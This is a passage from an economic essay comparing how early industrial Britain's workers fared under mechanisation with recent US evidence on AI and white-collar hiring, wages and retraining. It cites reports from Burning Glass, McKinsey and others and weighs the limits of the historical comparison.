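Crafts draws almost the opposite lesson from the period. He argues that technological progress was "regrettably slow" in much of the economy, and that faster progress would have helped workers because population growth was pushing wages down. This argument and his later finding that the labour share held up together imply that early industrial Britain does not show what rapid automation does to workers' share of income. That seems right for the country as a whole, but his claim that the real issue was the quality of work and not the quantity is hard to accept for the hundreds of parishes that reported too little work for women in 1834.

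Vipond argues that the pace of adoption matters most to people already in a trade. Slow mechanisation spared most bootmakers but closed the craft to newcomers, whereas AI may spread too fast to spare older workers.

Slow change is not always better for workers, however. Many handloom weavers would have been better off if the power loom had arrived before they learned the trade.

### Hiring in the United States in 2025 and 2026

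American data from the last two years resemble the bootmakers' experience more than the croppers'. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, so the shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected number. The researchers say that employers mostly never hired the missing workers.

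White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 0.6% a year. Craft bootmaking shrank more than three times as fast on average. Employers could easily cut that many white-collar jobs without layoffs, by not replacing some of the people who retire or resign.

It is much less clear that AI is responsible. The researchers name it only as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate of 1.5 million also assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, but that trend might have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI.

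Entry-level job advertisements are somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of all advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021–26. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. AI taking over routine junior tasks would produce this pattern, but it may also reflect unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic by technology companies, which use a lot of AI.

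*The Missing Rung*, by the newsletter writer ar1123, reports that a Harvard working paper that tracked 62 million workers found a similar pattern within firms. Junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI, without a wave of layoffs. Those companies may have differed from others in ways that also affected hiring.

AI might also lower pay without reducing the number of jobs. This happened to handloom weavers before 1820, though for other reasons. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations using records of how people used Anthropic's AI model, Claude. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations with the most AI use, with no detectable change in employment. But the largest effect, 24.3%, was among service workers, and top earners showed none, which is surprising for a technology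 used so much in office work. Some of the slowdown may reflect the end of the large pay rises that low-paid workers won after the pandemic.

Meanwhile, jobs outside white-collar work have grown by 4.4 million since April 2023. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites another Burning Glass analysis, which suggests that workers without a degree may have their best job market in years. This fits the compensation argument, although the growth may be unrelated to AI. Openings in construction may also be of little use to an accountant who cannot find a first job.

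The consultancy McKinsey expects a similar problem over the next decade. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) projects that the United States could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could switch with little or no retraining. Most of the declining jobs are low-paid, and about 85% of the growing ones require a credential. The projection depends heavily on its assumptions, but it shows how a country could have enough jobs in total while millions of people are unable to get them.

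### Where the comparison is weak

New technology now spreads much faster. Steam did not make its largest contribution to British growth until the 1850s, whereas Crafts estimates that information technology was already adding 1.5% a year to growth in American output per worker between 1995 and 2004. A firm can start using AI without building a mill, though it may need years to reorganise its work. The 1760s and 1770s are therefore a poor guide to how much time workers will have.

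AI can also do a much wider range of tasks than earlier machines. A spinning machine could only spin, which left weaving, clerical work and almost everything else to people. Schneider and Vipond describe the fear that AI will outcompete people at every kind of work, including any new work that it creates. Compensation would then fail, because extra spending would pay for more machines instead of more workers. Ricardo wrote in a letter of 1821 that if machines could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour. Jobs that need both physical skill and judgement may remain for some time, but the Industrial Revolution offers no example of a machine that could also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into.

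Schneider and Vipond nevertheless think the Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on a large enough scale. They liken forecasters who rely on recent decades to an economist in 1750, who could not have predicted the next century even with excellent data on the years before.

Displaced workers today can also vote, join unions, and claim pensions and unemployment benefit, none of which a handloom weaver could count on. But unemployment insurance offers little to a graduate whom nobody has hired, because in the United States, as under the British Act of 1911, people generally have to have worked before they can claim it. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, argues that governments should concentrate on full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. This would help people entering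 the workforce as well as those who have lost work, and employers competing for workers would have to offer better pay.
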